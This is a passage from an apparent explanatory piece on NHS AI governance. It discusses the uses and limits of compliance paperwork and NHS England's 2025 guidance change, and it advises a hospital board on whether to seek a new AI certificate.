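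The paperwork does have uses. A hospital preparing for review has to name the person responsible for each AI tool, and an outsider may notice a missing policy that staff have overlooked. The NHS has also tried to look beyond documents. NHS England's stated aim is for organisations to spend effort on "what works, not what ticks a compliance box", and its assessors test samples as well as reading policies. This proved difficult. In May 2025, partway through the year, NHS England changed the guidance to show how organisations could reasonably comply, after hospitals and auditors raised problems (NHS England's *Details of changes to the DSPT guidance and audit guidance* (2025)).

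The AI certificate is about six months old, so no one can know yet whether certified hospitals harm fewer patients or leak fewer records. Northmere could still apply, since the preparation overlaps with work it has to do anyway. Even with a certificate, its board should ask how many gaps the last clause check found and how many of them staff closed by the date they had promised.
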